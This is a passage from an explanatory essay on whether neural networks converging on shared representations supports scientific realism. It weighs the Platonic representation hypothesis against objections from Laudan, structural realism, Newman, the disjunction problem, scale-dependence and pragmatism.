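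Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separated the moves it preferred from inferior alternatives. They kept a direction only if another network could learn from examples of it, and if AlphaZero's own games captured it better than human games did. Then they tested four top grandmasters in three stages:

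1. The grandmasters solved chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts.
2. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to the puzzles.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four grandmasters did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. But there were only four of them, practice with unusual puzzles may account for some of the improvement, and the filter had already removed concepts that were hard to teach. Still, if the concepts were new, AlphaZero had found regularities in chess that centuries of human play had missed, so the network and strong human players didn't track exactly the same structure. The grandmasters could apparently learn some of these concepts from a few examples, though, which would be surprising if their representations of chess positions had little in common with AlphaZero's.

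## Would shared structure be the structure of the world?

Even if separately trained networks share some structure that their shared data and design can't fully explain, that structure could still be inaccurate, or accurate only about how people describe and photograph things. A realist therefore needs more evidence than agreement between networks.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

The claims that Ramidi and Scharp distinguish need different kinds of evidence:

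| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Networks share a common structure | Similarity scores above those for shuffled inputs; translation between networks without paired examples |
| The shared structure is growing | Calibrated scores for networks of increasing capability |
| The shared structure is accurate | A comparison with facts that researchers can check in some other way |
| Its accuracy is increasing | The same comparison for weaker and stronger networks |
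| It represents the fundamental structure of reality | An account of what is fundamental, and a comparison with that |

To test whether a structure is accurate, we have to compare a network with something other than a network, such as the measured energies of molecules. Similarity scores only compare networks with each other, which can't show that a structure is accurate, just as comparing five clocks can't show that any of them is right.

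Huh and colleagues offer some evidence that models are approaching an accurate representation of reality. They reasoned that if this were so, better-aligned models should also do better on practical tasks. The language models most aligned with DINOv2 did tend to do better on common sense and mathematics. But greater size could improve both alignment and test scores, and many newer models are better at mathematics without being better aligned.

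Huh and colleagues also predict that larger models will make fewer false statements and exaggerate the biases in their training data less, provided that the data are diverse and leave out little. They expect a larger model's biases to reflect the data's biases more accurately, which is different from describing the world accurately. If web pages misdescribe a group of people, a model that accurately reflects those pages would misdescribe the people too.

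Ramidi and Scharp argue against the claim about fundamental reality with examples of language that doesn't seem to describe anything fundamental. In an example from John Locke, the same room-temperature water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled, so "hot" and "cold" partly describe the perceiver. "Twice as hot" depends on the scale, since going from 5°C to 10°C doubles the number of degrees, but the same change in Fahrenheit is from 41 to 50. Words such as "and" don't seem to be about the world at all.

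These examples show that shared structure need not be fundamental, but convergent realists don't need it to be. Hearts don't appear in fundamental physics, yet biologists can have accurate beliefs about them. Huh and colleagues never say outright that networks represent a fundamental level. Ramidi and Scharp infer that view from the allegory of the cave.

### Does success show that a representation is accurate?

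Realists can apply the no-miracles argument to networks by pointing to generalisation, a network's ability to do well on inputs it wasn't trained on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, supply a useful premise by equating structure with compressibility. For example, an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce thousands of measurements of an ideal pendulum's position, so we don't need to store the measurements. Training data inherit such regularities from the world, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns or approximates them. A realist can add that it would be a miracle if many networks generalised well and came to represent their inputs similarly without finding a structure in the world.

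But new inputs usually come from the same source as the training data, so a network that recognises boats by the water around them will also succeed on new photographs. Its success is evidence about the process that produced the photographs, which includes the photographers as well as the boats they photograph.

Colin Howson argued in *Hume's Problem* (2000) that the no-miracles argument ignores how rare true theories may be. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible representations are accurate and that all 10 succeed on a test. If 5% of the other 990 also succeed, only about one in six of the successful representations is accurate, even though accurate representations are 20 times as likely to succeed as inaccurate ones. If only 0.1% of the inaccurate ones passed a more varied test, about 91% of the representations that passed would be accurate. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the no-miracles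 argument is strongest when networks succeed on many different tests.

Laudan attacked convergent realism by listing past theories that were successful in their time but whose central terms, on our present view, refer to nothing. They include the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and the theory that light is a vibration in an ether that fills space. Some of these theories made surprising predictions. Siméon Poisson deduced from Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which Poisson thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot, although the ether in Fresnel's theory does not exist.

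Laudan also argued that a theory can fail even if its central terms refer to real things. Atoms exist, but eighteenth-century atomic theory was so unsuccessful that most chemists abandoned it. He concluded that reference is neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

Hardin and Rosenberg defended convergent realism by arguing that a theory can be approximately true even if one of its central terms fails to refer. They also suggested that "ether" may have referred to the electromagnetic field, because the field causes the effects that physicists attributed to the ether. Laudan replied in 1984 that this second argument makes reference too easy. If a term refers to whatever causes the phenomena it was introduced to explain, then Aristotle was referring to curved spacetime when he described the natural motion of falling bodies.

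Some neural networks resemble the successful but false theories on Laudan's list. One recognised digits by their background colour, and some accurate image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape. If many networks learned to rely on the same colours, their representations would be successful and alike, but would misrepresent what makes a digit a 7. These cases show that agreement and success don't guarantee truth. They don't refute realism, because other successful representations may be accurate, but a realist has to say which part of a successful representation we should believe.

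### Structural realism

John Worrall's answer for scientific theories was that we should believe their structure. In *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?* (1989), he pointed out that Fresnel was wrong about the ether, but that his equations for reflected light survived unchanged in James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, one of the equations is, apart from its sign,

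reflected amplitude / incoming amplitude = sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

Here i is the angle at which the light arrives and r is the angle at which it continues into the glass. If i is 45° and r is 28°, the ratio is about 0.31. Intensity is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9% of this light. Fresnel thought the amplitude measured a movement of the ether and Maxwell thought it measured the strength of a field, but the equation is correct on either interpretation.

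Worrall's view explains the success of old theories without requiring their terms to refer, by saying that Fresnel, for example, succeeded because he had the relations right. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) defines structural realism more strongly, as the view that structures exist independently in nature and that science discovers them. Its rival, structural idealism, holds that people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it.

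Structural realism is the natural form of realism for neural networks, because a kernel contains only relations. It describes how similar a network's representation of a cat is to its representations of other things, but not what a cat is. Two networks can have the same kernel even though no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other, much as Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories of light share equations but disagree about what light is.

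A structural realist about networks should also be selective about which relations to believe in, because the trend in the evidence is clearest for neighbourhoods and much weaker for exact distances. A realist could compare this with temperature, where the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit never affects whether tomorrow will be hotter than today but can affect whether it will be "twice as hot". The order of similarities may likewise reflect the world even if their sizes reflect how we train the network.

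Culcu classified five influential machine learning papers and found no structural realists among their authors. Three papers fitted structural idealism. But one analyst classified them all, and the papers concerned topics such as interpretability, not convergence, so the result gives little guidance on how to interpret the evidence on convergence.

The comparison with Fresnel fails in one respect. His equation relates angles and amplitudes, which physicists can measure. A similarity of 0.96 between a cat and a dog has no unit, and nothing in the kernel determines which relation between real cats and dogs that number should match.

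### Is bare structure too easy to find?

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world, not the qualities of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that any collection with enough things in it has any structure we like, which is why a structural realist needs to specify the relation.

To see why, take the first section's kernel, in which the similarity is 0.96 for cat and dog, 0 for cat and truck, and 0.28 for dog and truck. Now choose any three objects, such as a spoon, a cloud and a bridge, and pair them with the cat, the dog and the truck. If φ stands for this pairing, we can define a relation between the new objects by

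R(φ(a), φ(b)) = K(a, b)

This gives the spoon and the cloud a value of 0.96, the spoon and the bridge 0, and the cloud and the bridge 0.28. The relation R exists in the mathematical sense, because a relation is just an assignment of values to pairs. So the claim that "some relation in the world has the same structure as the kernel" is true of any world with at least three things, and we learn nothing else about the world from it.

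This problem arises in practice when researchers fit flexible maps between networks. When a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, a linear map can usually produce any kernel on those inputs, so a perfect fit on them is not evidence of what the network has learned.

One reply is to count only natural relations, such as distance or cause, and exclude invented ones such as R. But then we need a way to recognise natural relations, and Ramidi and Scharp use an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show that this is difficult. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" reverses the colours. "Grue" looks artificial because its definition combines two colours with a date. But the simplicity of a definition depends on the vocabulary we start with. If we start with "grue" and "bleen", we need a date to define "green",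 because something is green if it is grue and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

Agreement between networks doesn't solve Goodman's problem. Every emerald in today's data is both green and grue. If all networks predict that emeralds first observed in 2051 will be green, they probably do so because their training favours the same way of extrapolating. They would make the same prediction even if those emeralds were going to be blue.

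A better reply is to name the relation in advance. Suppose a language model represents Paris as more similar to Brussels than to Rome, and we claim that it represents geographical distance. Paris is about 260 km from Brussels and 1,100 km from Rome, so the claim passes this test. It could have failed, and we can test it on thousands of other cities. We can also test the claim that a kernel matches pointwise mutual information (PMI), because the PMI of two colours depends on how often they occur together and we can't redefine it to fit the network.

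Specifying the relations we can observe doesn't fully protect realism about the ones we can't. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that if we specify a theory's observable relations and say only that some suitable unobserved relations exist, we claim little more than that the theory's observable predictions are true and that the world contains enough things. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggested in 2006 that structural realists could avoid this problem by requiring the unobserved relations to be lawlike or causal. For a network, this would mean testing whether its structure predicts what happens when we intervene in the world, not just which things occur together.

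Newman's objection defeats the idea that a kernel alone describes the world, but not realism about distance, energy or any other relation that we specify independently. That realism requires knowledge that isn't purely structural, and this knowledge comes from the researcher, not the kernel.

### Co-occurrence without a Platonic object

Huh and colleagues do specify a relation in their mathematical argument. It is pointwise mutual information (PMI), a statistic about which events occur together. *Reality and Practice* accepts this mathematics and the evidence of convergence, but argues that neither supports the Platonic interpretation. Researchers compare networks by their kernels, and the mathematical argument ends with PMI. Nothing in the argument requires an ideal object behind the events.

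Huh and colleagues come close to accepting this in a footnote. They mention scholars who think Plato uses his allegory to reject the idea of any true state of the world, and suggest that the probability distribution of the observations could itself be the Platonic reality. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend but weaker as a form of realism.

Even a perfect PMI kernel wouldn't contain the whole distribution. For example, two worlds could each produce a sequence of heads and tails. In the first, every toss is independent. In the second, tosses come in groups of three. The first two are independent, and the third is heads if they differ and tails if they match. In both worlds, any two tosses are equally likely to be heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads or tails-tails. Every PMI is therefore log[(1/4) / (1/4)] = 0, and the kernels are identical. But in the second world, anyone who knows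 the rule can predict every third toss. A language model could learn the rule because it uses more than pairs, but the result about PMI doesn't cover such a model.

The kernel also leaves out the direction of time. Huh and colleagues count two events as occurring together if they are close in time, whichever comes first. Lightning and thunder would have the same PMI if thunder always came before lightning. Two contrastive learners could therefore agree perfectly and both lack information we need to tell causes from effects.

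*Reality and Practice* offers another interpretation, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Wittgenstein thought that many categories depend on what he called family resemblance, which *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) describes as a network of partial overlaps with no feature that all members share. For example, we use the word "game" for chess, football and playing catch. Chess and football both have winners, and football and catch both involve a ball, but chess and catch share neither feature. A kernel can contain these overlaps without any ideal form of a game.

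On this interpretation, categories are useful summaries, and vision and language match because people use both in the same activities and under the same physical constraints. Because these activities change, the arrangement on which networks converge reflects only one period. For instance, "mouse" is now often close to "keyboard". We could test this interpretation by training some models on texts from 1900 and others on texts from 2020. If the arrangement depends mainly on human practice, the two groups should converge on different arrangements even with unlimited data. A realist would expect them to agree at least about things that haven't changed, such as how cats differ from dogs.

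The relational interpretation defeats the claim that the mathematics proves a Platonic object exists. But facts about which things occur together are still facts about the world, and physical constraints shape human practice. People mention cups and breaking together partly because cups break when they fall. A convergent realist who believes in such regularities, but not in ideal forms, can accept most of the argument.

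### What does a network's state represent?

Landau and Keren object that alignment doesn't determine what a network represents. Their argument begins with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in your brain occurs whenever you see a dog. The dog causes it, but so do the light reflected from the dog and the image on your retina, so causation alone doesn't explain why the state represents dogs rather than one of those. And if a horse in poor light sometimes causes the same state, we would like to say you have mistaken a horse for a dog. But if the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in poor light", and you haven't made a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

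The problem affects any claim that networks are accurate. Suppose one direction in a network is active for 1,000 photographs, of which 980 show dogs and 20 show horses in poor light. The direction is wrong in 2% of these cases if it represents dogs, but never wrong if it represents "dog or horse in poor light". The activations and the kernel are the same either way, so a second network with the same kernel would have the same ambiguity.

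Landau and Keren see a practical version of the problem in Gröger and colleagues' finding that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. The comparison is loose, because null calibration removes agreement that would appear even with randomly paired inputs, whereas the horse in poor light really does cause the state. Even a perfectly calibrated score would therefore leave the disjunction problem unsolved.

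Teleosemantic theories, associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, try to solve it by appealing to function. On these theories, a state represents dogs if its function is to indicate dogs, and it can malfunction just as a heart can. In animals, the function comes from evolution. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment challenges this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact copy of a person. The copy behaves exactly like the original, but it has no evolutionary history, so on these theories its states apparently represent nothing.

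Neural networks have no evolutionary history either, but on Nicholas Shea's theory their states could still have content. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. Training could play the same role for a network. If training penalizes a classifier for calling a horse a dog, that is a reason to say that the state behind its "dog" label has the function of indicating dogs. The function is less clear for a self-supervised network, whose training rewards it for reconstructing hidden parts of an image whether they show a dog or a horse.

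Landau and Keren recommend supporting a claim about content by finding the parts of the network that carry the information, tracing how later parts use it, and showing how it contributes to success and failure. In the example, researchers could get evidence that a similarity score can't provide by changing the activity along the direction and checking whether the network's answer changed from "dog" to something else.

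The objection matters more if we treat networks as theorists than if we treat them as instruments. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall without representing rainfall to the tree. Similarly, if many networks carry the same information about the world, they could be evidence for a structure in it even if their states had no content in the philosophers' sense. But convergent realism concerns theories, which can be true or false. To say that networks are approaching the truth in this sense, we need to know what content their states have. The objection therefore doesn't count against realism about the world, but it does mean that alignment alone can't show that networks' representations are increasingly true.

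### Human scales and instruments

Even if we knew what networks represent, their data would still cover only a narrow part of the world. Ramidi and Scharp point out that ordinary photographs record only visible light, with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres. The JPEG format discards details that people seldom notice, and sound recordings use sampling rates chosen for human ears. Ramidi and Scharp ask whether an intelligence from a very different planet would arrange its concepts in a similar way. If not, the structure we have found might be universal only on Earth.

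Scientific instruments extend this range, but scientists still decide what to measure, and they use theories to build the instruments and interpret the results. Data that depend on a theory can still count against it. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley designed their 1887 experiment to detect the earth's motion through the ether, and found almost none of the effect they expected.

A deeper problem is that physicists use different theories at different scales, and these theories don't always join smoothly. The limit that leads from one to the other is often singular, which means that what happens as a quantity approaches zero differs from what happens at zero. The following equation gives a simple example:

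εx² + x − 1 = 0

When ε = 0.01, the solutions are about 0.99 and −101. When ε = 0.0001, they are about 0.9999 and −10,001. As ε shrinks, one solution approaches 1, which is the solution when ε is zero. The other decreases towards minus infinity and has no counterpart at ε = 0.

Rainbows are a physical example. The theory that light travels in rays gives the angle of the rainbow correctly but predicts infinite brightness there. Wave theory predicts a finite brightness and faint extra bands. As the wavelength approaches zero, the peak grows without limit and the bands keep narrowing, so the wave description never converges to the ray description at that angle. Robert Batterman argues in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) that explaining such patterns requires ideas from both theories.

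If this is typical, improving a network's representation at one scale needn't lead to the right representation at another. A network could learn to predict rays more and more accurately without needing the concepts of wave theory. It may then be too simple to assume that every observation comes from one set of events with one best representation.

The choice of scale can also affect quantities that seem objective. In statistical mechanics, the Boltzmann entropy of a system is proportional to the natural logarithm of the number of detailed states that we group with its actual state. Suppose ten coins alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. If we group the possible arrangements by their number of heads, this one is in a group of 252, and the logarithm is 5.5. If we group them only by whether the first coin shows heads, it is in a group of 512, and the logarithm is 6.2, so the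 same coins have a higher entropy. Natural latents, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, raise a similar question about who chooses how to divide the system into parts.

Realists can reply that some groupings work much better than others and that people don't decide which ones do. Temperature and pressure predict what a gas will do to a piston, while the speed of one chosen molecule doesn't. Once we fix the scale and the question, the world determines the answer. The lack of a smooth limit also doesn't make ray theory useless or wave theory false.

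The argument from scale is therefore a reason to doubt that all networks will converge on a single representation for every purpose. It is compatible with a more modest realism, on which networks trained at a given scale can find real regularities at that scale. It also makes existing experiments weaker evidence about anything that people don't photograph, record or write about.

### Accurate, or only useful?

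Bosch and colleagues question whether accuracy is the right standard for representations. They grant that realism offers a simple explanation of why networks agree, which is that they all approximate the same world. Their alternative is pragmatism, which judges a representation by how useful it is for a system's goals. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and which actions are possible, not the position of every particle. Sharper vision can be a disadvantage because it takes time and energy to process, and a blurred shape is enough to warn an animal of a predator.

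Usefulness can favour inaccurate representations. Suppose a predator causes 5% of the rustles an animal hears. Fleeing uses one unit of energy, and staying when there is a predator does as much harm as losing 100 units. An animal that treats every rustle as a predator loses one unit per rustle, while one that ignores them all loses an average of five. The first animal does better, although it is wrong 95% of the time.

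But suppose the animal is injured and loses ten units by fleeing. It should stay, because it loses only five on average by staying. An animal that correctly represents the risk as 5% can do the right thing in both situations, while one that only registers "predator" can't. The more varied a system's goals are, the more useful accuracy becomes. The two sides differ mainly on this point, since Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. They accept that a system with a single special purpose may do well with shortcuts or representations "detached from reality".

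Bosch and colleagues doubt that general ability would remove the differences. A bee with a larger brain and more experience would still have a bee's senses and needs, so they don't expect it to acquire human representations. They allow that an enormous model might contain the perceptual worlds of every species, but they predict that it would need a way to select the relevant part for each one, so only parts of the model would resemble any particular animal's representations.

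The Umwelt hypothesis does not rule out representations that all systems share. Echolocation, sight and whiskers can all reveal a wall, but Bosch and colleagues think such cases arise because the animals' needs overlap, not because all systems are heading towards one best model. The two views therefore make different predictions:

| Question | One best representation | Umwelt hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
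| How do capable systems group? | In one cluster, with weaker systems scattered around it | In several clusters, according to the constraints they share |
| Why do systems differ? | Each has its own errors | They have adapted to different data, senses and goals |
| What happens with more data and capacity? | The differences shrink | Some systematic differences remain |

Suppose researchers train some small networks on photographs and others on sonar recordings of the same objects. Calibrated similarity is 0.5 between networks trained on the same kind of data and 0.2 between networks trained on different kinds. If both figures rise to 0.8 as the networks grow, limited capacity probably caused the difference. If the first rises to 0.8 but the second stays at 0.2, the networks form two clusters, as the Umwelt hypothesis predicts. An intermediate result, such as 0.8 and 0.5, could fit either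 view until researchers tested still larger networks.

Two lasting clusters would count against a single best representation, but they wouldn't show that either cluster was inaccurate. Bees see ultraviolet patterns that really are on the flower, and bats use echolocation to find a moth's real position. Bosch and colleagues recommend pragmatism because it suits the practice of neuroscience, whether or not philosophers settle the debate about realism. A realist can accept that different systems find different parts of the world's structure, but then has to give up the idea that disagreement between capable systems always indicates error.
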